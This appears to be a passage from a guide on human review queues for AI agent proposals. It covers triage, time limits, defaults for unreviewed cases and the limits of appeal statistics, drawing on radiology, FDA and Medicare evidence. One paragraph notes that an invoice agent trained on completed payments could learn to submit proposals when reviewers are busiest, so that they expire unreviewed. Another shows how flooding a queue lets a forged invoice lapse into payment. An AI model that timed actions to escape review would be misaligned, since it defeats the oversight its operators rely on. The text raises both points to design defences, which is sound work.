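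Suppose the software flags a fifth of the 66 proposals that arrive each hour, or 13.2. C is 0.835 and the team can finish 70 cases an hour, so R is 0.72 minutes. Flagged proposals use 13.2/70 of capacity, so ρ₁ is 0.189, and all proposals together use 66/70, so ρ is 0.943. Flagged proposals then wait 0.9 minutes on average and unflagged ones 15.4. The overall average is 12.5 minutes (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 15.4), the same as without flagging. Almost no flagged proposals start late, but 37% of unflagged ones do, up from 31% without flagging.

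If the flag catches 80% of the dangerous proposals, the average wait for a dangerous one falls from 12.5 minutes to 3.8, and the share that start late falls from 31% to about 7%. But the 20% it misses wait an average of 15.4 minutes, longer than they would without triage. Even a mediocre flag shortens the average wait for dangerous proposals, because a flag that marks a fifth of all cases only has to catch more than a fifth of the dangerous ones. The missed cases may well be the worst ones, though, if the forgeries that get past the flag also deceive the reviewer.

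Flagging more proposals catches more of the dangerous ones but makes both flagged and unflagged proposals wait longer. If the software flags half of all proposals, the flagged ones wait 1.4 minutes and the rest wait 23.7. If it flags nine in ten, the flagged ones wait 4.7 minutes and the rest wait 83.

The flag also matters less when the team has spare capacity. At 60 proposals an hour, it shortens the wait for flagged cases by three minutes and lengthens it for the others by less than one.

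### AI-ordered worklists in radiology

Hospitals already use AI to reorder scans for radiologists, so they offer the closest real test of these formulas. Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled a radiologist who spends 30 minutes on each brain scan and is busy 80% of the time. An AI flags one kind of stroke, a blockage in a large artery. As they made the AI more sensitive, the time saved for patients with a blockage peaked when the AI wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without one. At that point, patients with a type of brain bleed that the AI didn't look for waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. With more false alarms, their extra wait rose to around 50 minutes.

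When the researchers added a second AI for that type of bleed, those patients also waited less. Patients with another urgent type of bleed, which neither AI looked for, then waited considerably longer. The invoice company would have the same problem if it had flags for forged and duplicate invoices but none for changed bank details. An evaluation that timed only forgeries and duplicates would find an improvement and miss the longer wait for invoices with changed bank details.

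*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine et al., 2023) describes an earlier FDA model, which predicted that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Records from the University of Chicago's hospital are consistent with this. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus et al., 2025) compared reporting times for patients with blood clots in the lungs before and after the hospital introduced AI triage. During working hours, the average time from scan to report fell from 69 minutes to 47. At night and on weekends, when fewer scans arrived, it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

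These averages include clots that the AI missed, so they show the net benefit to all patients with clots but not the added delay for those whose clots were missed. In this hospital, those patients probably waited only slightly longer than under the old system, because scans with clots were only 0.3% of everything these radiologists read, and moving them forward would hardly delay the rest. Flagging a fifth of all cases would delay the unflagged ones much more.

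*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) compared waiting times for head scans that software had flagged and those it hadn't. Among outpatients, radiologists opened flagged scans after 70 minutes on average and unflagged ones after 674. For emergency patients, the difference was only 13 minutes, probably because radiologists already read those scans quickly, and it could have been due to chance. The software missed about one in nine brain bleeds, and those scans waited among the unflagged ones. The study didn't time the missed bleeds separately or measure waits before the software was introduced, so it can't show whether triage made those scans wait longer.

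*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. The trusts switched AI prioritisation on and off on randomly chosen days, and the analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays. Prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

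In the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza attributed the delay to the steps after the X-ray report, such as booking a CT scan and a clinic appointment. In an earlier study by members of the same team, reporting X-rays immediately and sending patients for a CT scan the same day halved the median time to diagnosis, from 63 days to 32. Likewise, reviewing a forged invoice sooner saves no money if the order to stop payment then waits in another department's inbox.

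Woznitza and colleagues also looked at cancers that the AI had failed to flag.

| First reading of the X-ray | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI and radiologist both found it abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Only the radiologist found it abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Only the AI found it abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Both found it normal | 33 | 177 |

When the AI missed an abnormality but the radiologist caught it, diagnosis took 12 days longer, though there were only 22 such cases and the difference could be due to chance. Delays were much longer when the radiologist found nothing. The table doesn't isolate the effect of being at the back of the queue, because it combines days with and without prioritisation, and because cancers that are hard to see probably take longer to diagnose in any system. It does suggest that what the reviewer finds matters more than when the review takes place.

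Reordering can only move waiting time from one case to another, whereas faster reviews can shorten every wait. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a Singapore hospital of an AI that prioritized chest X-rays and drafted the reports. The median time spent on a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 for normal ones. The time for normal X-rays fell by almost the same proportion despite their lower priority, so most of the improvement must have come from faster reporting. The study did not assess the accuracy of the reports.

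### Protecting the cases at the back

One simple protection is to move any case to the front once it has waited a set maximum time, whatever its score. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulation of about a million X-rays, based on records from a hospital in Hamburg. At its main setting, the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs, the most urgent finding.

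| Order of review | Average time to report, collapsed lung | Longest time to report, collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 80 min | 890 min |
| AI priority | 36 min | 1,178 min |
| AI priority, more sensitive setting | 37 min | 1,293 min |
| AI priority with a maximum wait | 39 min | 979 min |
| Perfect AI priority | 30 min | 320 min |

AI priority more than halved the average time but increased the longest time by nearly five hours, because when the AI missed a collapsed lung, it sometimes sent the X-ray to the back of the queue. Making the AI more sensitive, so that it missed only 5%, didn't help, because it also raised more false alarms, which put more X-rays ahead of any collapsed lung it still missed. The maximum wait removed most of the extra delay and added only three minutes to the average time.

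A maximum wait works only if reviewers have spare capacity. In the running example, a cap of 12 minutes would leave three minutes before the limit. Without a cap, about 12% of unflagged cases wait longer than 12 minutes when 60 cases arrive an hour, but 43% do when 66 arrive. In the busier queue, so many unflagged cases would reach the cap and move to the front that they would delay the flagged ones. One remedy is to place cases that reach the cap behind the flagged cases but ahead of all others. Newer unflagged cases then can't overtake a low-scoring case that has reached the cap, but its review within the limit still isn't guaranteed.

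*Ageing* is a more gradual version, in which a case's priority rises as it waits. If a proposal's priority starts at its expected harm in euros and rises by €5 a minute, a €20 proposal that has waited ten minutes ranks level with a new €70 one. At a very high rate the queue becomes oldest first, and at a very low rate the cases at the back may never be reviewed. With a hard time limit, priority should rise slowly at first and steeply near the limit, then drop to zero once a reviewer can no longer finish in time.

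An organisation can also reserve some reviewers for low-priority cases, as the asylum offices did in 2024, so that these cases still get reviewed during a surge in flags. If an update to the invoice agents' software raised the number of flagged proposals from 13 an hour to 70, the flagged proposals would occupy all seven reviewers, and unflagged proposals would get no review. Reserving one reviewer for unflagged proposals would ensure that ten of them still get reviewed each hour. At the usual 13 flagged proposals an hour, this would cause little delay, because the other six reviewers could still start flagged proposals within about 1.3 minutes on average.

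If the reserved reviewer picks some of those cases at random, without seeing their software scores, the random picks also serve as an audit sample of what the flag misses.

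## Setting the time limit and deciding what happens when it expires

Fewer cases expire under a longer time limit. With seven reviewers and 60 proposals an hour, by Erlang's formula, 5% of reviews would start late under a 15-minute limit, 2.2% under 20 minutes and 0.4% under 30. If the limit is company policy and the action stays reversible that long, extending it may be cheaper than hiring an eighth reviewer. But a limit also affects the cases that reviewers reach in time, because people who benefit from meeting a deadline may settle for less evidence.

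### Why a deadline lowers the bar

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, model an official who examines a new drug and can either approve it or wait for more evidence. The official can't observe the drug's true quality, but knows that drugs have an average quality of m with variance s, and receives noisy test results. After t months, the official's estimate is

> estimate = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

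Here x is the sum of the results so far and σ² measures how noisy they are. Suppose m is 0, s is 1, σ² is 4 and the results average 1 a month. The estimate is 0.5 after four months and 0.75 after 12, because the official gradually trusts the results more and the starting assumption less. The model also lowers the estimate when serious side effects turn up more often than expected.

The official approves the drug as soon as the estimate reaches a certain bar. If the official earns a bonus D for approving by a set date, the bar is lower until then by

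> δ × D

where δ (delta) is the rate at which the official discounts future rewards. Waiting now means getting the bonus later or losing it, so the official accepts weaker evidence. When the deadline passes, the bar jumps back up. Suppose it normally stands at 0.75 (in the model it also drifts down over time), the bonus is worth 5 and δ is 5% a month. The bar falls to 0.5, and the official approves the drug in the example after four months instead of 12. If the early results were lucky and the next eight months would have pulled the estimate down, the official has approved a bad drug.

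Any drug that would have passed the higher bar also passes the lower one, at the same time or sooner. Reviews therefore get shorter on average, and the official approves every bad drug that would have passed the higher bar, plus some others. In Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations, with a bonus available for 26 periods, the average time to approval was 75.8 periods when the bonus was 0.5 and 11.4 when it was 10. Wrong approvals rose steeply as the bonus increased from 11 to 13, but hardly changed as it increased within the small or very large ranges. The units have no real-world equivalent, but the results suggest that a company could try a modest reward for punctuality, see no harm, and then do a lot of damage by raising it slightly.

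A deadline can also make approval times less predictable. Suppose that without one, six drugs take 12 months each and four take 14, for an average of 12.8 months and a standard deviation of about one month. With a bonus for approval within ten months, the official approves the first six after nine months, while the other four still take 14. The average falls to 11 months, but the standard deviation rises to about two and a half months.

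In the model, a later deadline leads to more wrong approvals because the bar for approval stays low for longer. This need not conflict with the evidence that people make fewer errors when they have more time, because the official in the model can keep studying a drug after the deadline and loses only the bonus. When the reviewer loses the case at a hard limit, a later limit also gives them time to gather more evidence, so the model applies better to soft targets than to hard limits.

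Carpenter and Grimmer point out that the model also has no queue. The official in it can't reject a drug, only keep waiting. A reviewer who earns the same bonus for approving or refusing could collect it by refusing, so wrong refusals might also rise. A company that wants to reward punctuality should at least count "refuse" and "I can't tell yet" as answers given on time.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

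In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers. The agency agreed to decide most applications for "priority" drugs, such as those for diseases without a satisfactory treatment, within six months, and most other applications within 12 months. In 1997 the 12-month target became ten months. Missing the targets could put the fees at risk.

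The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval in month six was about eight times as high as in month four and nearly 12 times as high as in month eight. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in month six than in either of those months. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month ten under the ten-month deadline. Little besides the deadline could explain that shift.

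It is much less certain whether the drugs approved at the last moment were more dangerous. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first test in March 2008, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. This happened to 14% of the 97 drugs approved within two months of the deadline and 3% of the 216 others.

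The FDA disputed the data at once. Its staff couldn't reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as reported in Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the study's data, fewer than a third of approvals came that late, so the two sides disagreed even about which drugs belonged in which group.

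That July, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, including four or five missing warnings, but argued that the FDA's own records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, against 5% of the 226 others. The ratio between the two rates had fallen from more than 4 to 3. It also rests on few drugs with severe problems, about 13 in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. If five of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%.

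The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal, after controlling for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status, the year of application and the company's experience. Both estimates are imprecise, and the standard error for withdrawals is compatible with anything from about 1.5 to more than 30 times the odds. The link remained in many of their alternative analyses, including some that compared only similar drugs, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For example, a drug that is hard to judge may take reviewers until the deadline and also be more dangerous.

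In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli removed what they describe as several clear errors from the data, added factors they considered obvious omissions, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also challenged the 2008 study. There were so few withdrawals and warnings that a non-significant result doesn't show that late approvals are safe. The reanalysis does show that the finding depends on disputed choices about the data.

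Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that, apart from priority status and having a black box warning from the start, the easily measured features of a drug review generally didn't predict later safety problems. They concluded that such problems may be impossible to detect before a drug is on sale, in which case a longer review wouldn't help.

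*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often the two groups received warnings. This is evidence against the claim that the law made drugs less safe overall, but it doesn't rule out harm from last-minute approvals. The FDA nearly doubled its reviewing staff between 1988 and 2002, and better reviews of other drugs could have offset that harm.

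A separate study of 222 new drugs in the medical journal *JAMA* supports the link. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as others, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, which suggests that speed alone isn't the danger. The quickest reviews may be of the easiest drugs, or the harm may come from rushing the last steps. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the last steps, because reviewers settle a drug's label late in the process, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush labeling.

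### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Reviewers also seem to hurry to meet dates that have no official meaning. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that the United States issued 15% of its drug approvals in December, and a group of European and Asian regulators issued 21% of theirs. An even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, and they rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think officials are finishing pending work before these dates.

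Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months. The excess was larger in years when regulators left more approvals until December. These reports are a rough measure because popular drugs generate more of them, but the American result held when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely people used each drug. December drugs were also no more novel than others, which makes it less likely that regulators saved the hardest cases for the end of the year.

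The drug evidence therefore firmly supports the claim that deadlines make decisions bunch together. It moderately supports the claim that rushed decisions are worse, because the same pattern appears in different data and patent examiners also grant more weak patents when short of time. The size of the effect is unknown, so the "three to seven times the risk" figure is not reliable enough for planning.

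A company can measure how time limits affect errors in its own queue better than anyone could with drug approvals, because it can set the limits at random. It could randomly give half of its proposals 15 minutes and the other half 20, then carefully check a sample of approvals from each group. Difficult proposals would be about equally common in both groups, so a higher error rate under the shorter limit would be due to the limit. The company should also check approvals made in the last few minutes of a shift, when reviewers may be rushing to finish their remaining work.

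### When nobody decides in time

Some cases will run out of time however well the company sets the limit. The company then has five options, all of which public agencies have used: allow the action, refuse it, extend the limit, pass the case to another reviewer, or take a temporary, reversible step.

A 1938 American law allowed new drugs by default. A company could start selling one 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data inadequate. She kept the drug off the American market only by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time and so extended the review. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects and affected thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended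 automatic approval.

Refusal by default applies to people who seek compensation for negligence by American federal employees. They must first file a claim with the agency responsible. If the agency hasn't decided within six months, they can treat the silence as a refusal and sue, so the delay can't keep them out of court. If the invoice software refuses a payment because nobody reviewed it, the supplier likewise needs a way to get a real decision. The refusal should also state that no one looked at the invoice, because otherwise the supplier may waste time trying to correct one that had nothing wrong with it.

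When the FDA misses a target date, its default is now to continue the review while the drug stays off the market. KFF Health News reported that in 2008 the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary, and that Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug evaluation director, called the deadlines "guidelines". Extending the review avoids a forced decision, but the case can then remain undecided for a long time. A late drug no longer counts towards the FDA's targets, so officials have less reason to hurry, and Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals fell off after the deadline. Industry executives quoted in Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* asked the agency to announce a new date whenever it missed one. An extended case in a review queue also needs a new limit, and a different default if that limit expires.

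Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, lets some overdue appeals move up to another reviewer. If the office that hears appeals hasn't decided one within 90 days, the person or hospital appealing may be able to send it to the next level, the Medicare Appeals Council, according to the US health department's *Escalation Rights* page. The Council then has 180 days, twice its usual limit, under the rule in FindLaw's *Medicare Appeals Council review*. An appeal that should have taken 90 days can therefore take 270 without the Council missing its deadline. People with overdue appeals under Part D, which covers prescription drugs, can't move them up, according to a manual from the health department.

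This default hasn't prevented backlogs. The average wait at the hearing office passed 400 days in 2014 and reached nearly 820 within about two years, according to I Advance Senior Care's *GAO report*. ICD10monitor's *Medicare Appeals Backlog Shifts to Medicare Appeals Council* reports that a backlog has since built up at the Council. Passing cases on helps only if the next reviewer has spare time. If the invoice company's senior reviewer can take ten cases an hour and a burst leaves 39 overdue, most of them will still be waiting an hour later.

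As an interim measure, the Social Security Administration must start paying disability benefits if a judge has awarded them but the agency takes more than 110 days to make the decision final. If the final decision goes against the claimant, the payments stop, but the claimant keeps the money already received unless there was fraud. The measure is therefore only partly reversible, and Congress chose to have the government bear the cost of its own delay. The invoice company could move the money for an unreviewed payment into a holding account, so that a reviewer could still cancel the payment or approve it for immediate release.

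Agencies rarely handle the same kind of case under two different defaults, so none of these examples shows how many errors one default causes compared with another. A company can find out by checking a random sample of its own expired cases.

### Time limits for removing online posts

Laws on harmful online content set some of the shortest review deadlines. An EU regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to remove a post after an order from a national authority. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts, and usually seven days for less obvious cases. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after a valid request from the person shown.

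These deadlines require different amounts of judgement. Under the EU regulation, an authority has already decided that the post is illegal, so the platform mainly needs someone available to act. When an ordinary user complains, the platform has to judge the post itself before the time runs out, and its decision depends on which mistake costs it more. If leaving up an illegal post brings an expected penalty of €1,000 and removing a legal one costs €1 in lost business, removal is cheaper for any post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If each post had a 1% chance, the platform would minimize its expected costs by removing them all, taking down 99 legal posts for each illegal one.

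France's Constitutional Council used similar reasoning in 2020, when it struck down the main provisions of a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove certain kinds of obviously illegal content. The judges concluded that such a short deadline, with penalties for even a single failure, would encourage platforms to remove posts whether or not they were illegal. The provisions never took effect, so this prediction was not tested. Carpenter and Grimmer's model covers the opposite case, in which a reward for approving in time leads to wrong approvals.

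### What each default costs

Suppose the invoice agents and their reviewers now work around the clock, and bursts cause 5% of the 60 proposals an hour to expire, or about 72 a day. If 2% of the expired proposals are harmful, allowing them all lets through about 1.4 harmful payments a day, and refusing them all blocks about 71 sound ones.

Let p be the share of expired proposals that are harmful, H the cost of a harmful payment and B the cost of wrongly blocking a sound one. Allowing costs p × H per expired proposal on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × B. Allowing is therefore cheaper only if

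> H/B < (1 − p)/p

With p at 2%, the right side is 49, so allowing is cheaper only if a harmful payment costs less than 49 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. The number of expired proposals doesn't affect the choice, but p affects it strongly. The break-even ratio is 199 if 0.5% of expired proposals are harmful and 9 if 10% are.

The company has to measure p among expired proposals, because they can differ from the rest. They are safer than average if reviewers take the riskiest cases first, but may be more dangerous if reviewers put off the long and confusing ones.

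Suppose a wrongly blocked invoice costs €10 in phone calls and late fees, and a harmful payment costs €1,000. The company could also extend the limit by 15 minutes and have someone review the case. This would cost €3 for the reviewer's time, €1 for the delay and €2.90 in expected losses from the 14.5% of harmful payments that a six-minute review is assumed to miss.

| What happens on expiry | Cost per expired proposal | Cost per day |
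|---|---|---|
| Allow | €20.00 | €1,440 |
| Refuse | €9.80 | €706 |
| Extend and review | €6.90 | €497 |

Extending is cheapest here, but only if the reviewers can catch up. If each extension causes another case to expire and the software refuses that case, the company pays €6.90 plus €9.80, so refusing the first case would be cheaper. Extensions therefore suit short bursts of cases but only add work during steady overload.

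The default can depend on the size of the payment. If wrongly blocking an invoice costs €10 whatever its size, and a forged invoice costs the company its full amount, the break-even point is €490. When the review time expires, the software could allow payments below that amount and refuse larger ones or extend their time limit.

### Running out the clock

People change what they submit when they know the default. If the company allows unreviewed payments under €490, a forger will send invoices for €480. If this raises the share of forgeries among small expired invoices from 2% to 10%, the break-even point falls to €90, and the rule that looked cheapest now loses money. The company can't simply rely on a value of p it measured before the forgers learned the rule.

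A forger can also make an invoice expire deliberately. Suppose all seven reviewers are free, each review takes six minutes, and reviewers take the oldest case first. Someone who submits 21 harmless invoices that need approval, followed immediately by a forged one, keeps every reviewer busy for 18 minutes. The forged invoice expires after 15 minutes, and the company pays it. Refusing expired invoices by default would prevent this, but someone who wanted to hurt a rival supplier could then flood the queue until the rival's invoices expired.

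If a company trains its invoice agent further on how many payments go through, and counts unreviewed payments as successes, training can reinforce submitting proposals when reviewers are busiest, even if nobody intends it. The company should leave expired cases out of the agent's training data or count them as unresolved.

Delay can benefit someone even when the default is neutral. Before 2007, makers of brand-name drugs could file petitions with the FDA when a cheaper generic version was about to appear, and lawmakers worried that many companies did so only to delay the generic. Congress responded by giving the FDA 180 days to answer the petitions, as KFF Health News reported. But Congress provided no extra money, and the head of the FDA warned that meeting the limit could cause the agency to fall behind on other duties.

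If the Medicare Appeals Council misses its deadline, the hospital or doctor appealing can take the case to federal court. ICD10monitor openly advises them to consider doing this on the 91st day, partly because the prospect of a lawsuit can make the government more willing to settle. This strategy is legitimate and gives the Council a reason to be punctual, but because of the deadline, federal court can also receive cases that the Council might have resolved in another week.

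But people don't always exploit a predictable rush. Cohen and colleagues checked whether companies timed their riskier drugs to fall due in December, when reviews seemed to be laxer. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, and if anything slightly fewer. Drug companies may gain too little from a lax review to delay a valuable product, or may not be able to control the timing closely enough. Neither explanation applies to a forger who can submit an invoice at any minute.

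Reviewers can manipulate the clock too. Kelsey restarted it to protect the public, but a reviewer who wants good statistics can send cases back as "incomplete" just before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection just before an FDA deadline often simply returns the work to the company. The software should record every pause and restart, who ordered it, and why.

The best protection is a default that gives no benefit to the person causing the delay. With a holding account, a forger who floods the queue gets no money until a reviewer has looked at the invoice, and a rival's payment is only delayed. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which regulators recheck approvals from the busiest periods before the drugs go on sale. The invoice company could hold payments approved in the last two minutes of the limit for another hour and recheck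 some of them. This works only if the company rechecks them at a quieter time, because otherwise the holding account becomes another queue.

### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing by default leaves things as they are, which is safe only if things are safe now. Suppose a different agent monitors the company's network and proposes to disconnect a server that an attacker seems to have broken into. Disconnecting a healthy server costs €500 in lost work, and leaving a compromised one connected costs €5,000. If 98% of such proposals are right, allowing an unreviewed one costs €10 on average and refusing it costs €4,900. If the company refused every agent's unreviewed proposals, as it does for invoices, attackers would have more time whenever its reviewers were busy.

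The same is true of decisions about people. Patients can die waiting for a drug that works, and Carpenter and Grimmer stress that faster approval may be worth the additional errors. A refused benefit claim can leave someone without an income. In such cases the harm from blocking, B, grows with every day of delay, so a default that was right for the first hour may be wrong after a week.

Refusing can also be dangerous partway through a task. An agent moving customer records to a new database may already have shut down the old one when it asks for permission to switch on the new one. If the request expires and the software refuses it, customers have no working database. The reviewer should approve the whole sequence before the agent starts, and the agent should keep the old database running until someone has confirmed that the new one works.

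## Queues that can correct only one kind of error

An appeals queue mostly corrects wrong refusals, because suppliers complain when their valid invoices are refused but forgers don't report that they were paid. Suppose that in one month a company's invoice system refuses 50 valid invoices and pays 50 forged ones. Forty of the refused suppliers complain, and reviewers reverse 36 of the refusals. An accountant finds one forged payment by chance. The correction rate is 72% for wrong refusals and 2% for wrong payments. Pooling them gives 37%, which understates the first rate and overstates the second.

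Approval gates create a different asymmetry, because reviewers see only the proposals that the software flagged. If 90 of every 100 flagged invoices turn out to be fine, managers have plenty of evidence that they should flag fewer, but none that they should flag more. Gates also leave out decisions not to act. If the network agent wrongly leaves a compromised server connected, nothing enters the queue.

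Customers can put the same one-sided pressure on the company that sells a system. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), police departments that buy PredPol, a crime-prediction program, will complain if it misses a crime but not if it flags one that doesn't happen. A seller that listens only to its customers would make the program flag more and more.

### Why a high overturn rate is not an error rate

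The private insurers that provide Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage require patients to get approval before some kinds of care. Insurers decided nearly 53 million approval requests in 2024, some with the help of AI, and refused 4.1 million at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those.

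It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all refusals were wrong. But the people who appeal may have much stronger cases than those who don't. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and o the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal ended correctly, the share of wrong refusals must lie between two limits:

> lowest = a × o
>
> highest = 1 − a × (1 − o)

The share of refusals that were wrong is lowest if every unappealed refusal was right, and highest if all of them were wrong. For 2024, the share was between 9.3% (about 380,000 refusals) and 97.8% (about four million). Appeals corrected every wrong refusal if the true share was 9.3%, but fewer than one in ten if it was 97.8%.

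Overturn rates don't even show which refusals are worse. The health department's inspector general examined three kinds of care that patients may need after a hospital stay, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the results. The last column of the table applies the two limits.

| Type of care | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of refusals that were wrong |
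|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Appeals over skilled nursing succeeded more than twice as often as the others, but the three ranges overlap almost completely. The HHS inspector general's report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, cautiously concludes from the 95% that some patients were initially refused care they needed and that the refusals nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

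Even the lower limit depends on why refusals were overturned. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, in which case the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. If this explained half of the successful appeals, the lower limit for all services would fall from 9.3% to 4.6%. Insurers also decide the first appeal themselves. If they uphold a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to give in at the first appeal, so part of the high overturn rate may reflect their wish to avoid independent review.

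In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to the newest figures, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure can't be used to tell whether refusals improved after 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the two limits for 2025.

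These figures provide no information about wrong approvals, because patients have no reason to appeal an approval. Insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were for unnecessary care, insurers wrongly approved about 487,000 requests, slightly more than the total number of appeals that year.

### Harsh judges whose orders nobody appeals

An appeals process can also fail to show which decision-makers are making the mistakes. *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (Hausman, 2016) followed more than two million American immigration cases from the early 1990s to 2014 in government data obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, so judges in the same court should receive similar cases on average. Yet in some courts the chance of a deportation order differed by up to 40 percentage points between judges, according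 to a law firm's summary, *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (Fragomen, 2015).

Immigration judges who ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues were no more likely to have their orders reversed on appeal, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*. Appeals therefore weren't correcting excessive harshness. Hausman's explanation is that harsh judges also decide faster, sometimes by months or years. A lawyer costs thousands of dollars, and people who get a quick order often haven't found one. Immigrants without lawyers rarely appeal, so the appeals board rarely sees these quick orders.

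Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient one orders 40 people deported, of whom 20 appeal and four win. The harsh one orders 80 deported, of whom 20 appeal and eight win. The board has reversed 10% of each judge's orders, which makes them look equally accurate even though, if each case has one right answer, they made at least 40 wrong decisions between them. The board reversed only 12. After the appeals, 36 of the lenient judge's deportation orders and 72 of the harsh judge's still stand.

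Random assignment makes it unlikely that harsh judges received weaker cases. It doesn't prove that speed prevented the appeals, because fast judges may differ from slow ones in other ways. The data also can't show which judge was right, and the study left out everyone the government detained during their case. A later experiment supports one step of the explanation. Benson, Coviello and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Representation in Immigration Courts*, sent law students to observe randomly chosen judges. When an observer was present, the judge was more likely to adjourn the first hearing to give the immigrant time to look for a lawyer, which means that judges have discretion over this time.

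The invoice company would face the same problem if it compared two agents by how often reviewers overturn their refusals. An agent that refuses without giving a reason or an address for complaints could look better than one that explains its refusals.

### Removed posts and posts left up

Social media users whose posts are removed have a clear reason to object, but people who reported a harmful post may not bother to appeal if their report is rejected. In the first half of 2025, the blogging platform Tumblr received 6,215 appeals, excluding duplicates, from users it had acted against, and 3,255 succeeded (Automattic's *Report Appeals*). In the second half of the year, it received 153 appeals from people whose reports it had rejected, but 144 of these turned out not to contest an earlier report. One of the other nine succeeded (Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*).

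A queue can also receive more disputes about posts left up than about posts removed. The EU's Digital Services Act lets people take disputes with platforms to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about harmful posts that platforms had left up, but only about 2,000 about posts they had removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). When its staff could see the post, they disagreed with the platform in 63% of the disputes about posts left up and 52% of those about removals.

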